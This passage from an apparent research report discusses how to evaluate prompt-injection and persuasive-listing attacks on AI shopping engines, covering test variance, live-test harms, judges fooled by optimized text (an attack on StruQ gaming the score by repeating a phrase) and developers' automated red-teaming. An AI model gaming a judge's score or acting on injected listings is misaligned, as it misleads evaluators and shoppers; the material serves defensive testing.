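Repeating a query reduces only the error that comes from variation among answers to that query. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 percentage points for success rates across queries and 40 points for single answers to the same query. Asking 20 queries ten times each then gives a standard error of about 7 points, while asking 100 queries twice each gives about 4 points, although both tests use 200 answers.

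Published figures on variation are only a rough guide to the values a platform should use. Nimase and colleagues measured how much results from offline models varied when the product order was shuffled. The audit that Martinez cites measured change over time, and found that few of the pages in Google's AI Overviews overlapped after two months. Neither shows how much a live engine's answers differ between two runs on the same afternoon. The platform would have to measure this first by repeating queries without an attack. It should then alternate between the original and the edited listing, so that an update halfway through the test affects both equally.

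A live test can also do harm. If the edited listing succeeds, real shoppers may buy a worse blender and an honest seller may lose sales. Using an invented product avoids misleading buyers about something on sale, but it can still take a real seller's place in the answer. The platform can avoid this harm by sending copies of real queries to a second engine whose answers shoppers never see. Outside researchers seldom have this option, but they can alter the search results on their own computers before the model receives them, as Zhang and colleagues did, or confine the engine to their own website, as Chen and colleagues did. Both methods protect the public but leave out part of the competition that a real page faces.

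### Judges that can be fooled

Many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. An optimizer that works towards this judge's score may raise it without achieving the real goal. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the defence StruQ, their program earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo it. This showed only that language models tend to repeat what they have read. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand, and in the human competition they had people rule on appeals when the automatic scoring went wrong.

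A shopping platform can measure a listing's position without a judge, and should do so wherever possible. It still needs a judge to decide whether the listing is misleading. That judge should not be the model the attacker optimized against, nor ideally the one that wrote the attack. In one test by Damianakis and Psounis, Qwen3.6-35B was the target, the attacker and the judge, and also simulated the agent's tools, so any blind spot in that model could have affected every part of the result.

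People should check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including attacks that it counted as failures. If the judge recognizes a share a of real successes and wrongly counts a share b of failures as successes, then

true success rate = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the judge reports a success rate of 30%, and the checks show that it recognizes 90% of real successes but counts 15% of failures as successes. The true rate is then (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. The sample used for these checks has to come from the final attacks, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary text may make many more mistakes on text optimized to deceive it.

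### What AI developers do

The large AI developers already use automated attackers to test defences against prompt injection, and feed successful attacks back into training. Damianakis and Psounis describe some of this work. Google rewards its attacking system for finding new techniques rather than rewording old ones. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow set of strategies when it trained against a single defender, and OpenAI now requires it to vary its attacks. Anthropic warns in a system card that fixed collections of attacks "can provide a false sense of security". In some of its tests, it gives attackers more information and more attempts than real attackers would usually have.

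The companies also use fixed tests. Anthropic and Google replay attacks from a public competition, which makes models easier to compare but has the weaknesses of any fixed test. Outsiders cannot repeat much of the adaptive work. Damianakis and Psounis found no public code for GPT-Red, and the companies judge the variety of their attacks by inspection or with lists of strategies that are unpublished or specific to one target.

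This work also concerns injected commands, for which success is fairly easy to define because the agent either sends the phishing link or does not. A search company could apply the same methods to persuasive listings, automating the attacks and measuring the change in rank, but it would still need people to decide which of the successful listings deserved to rise.
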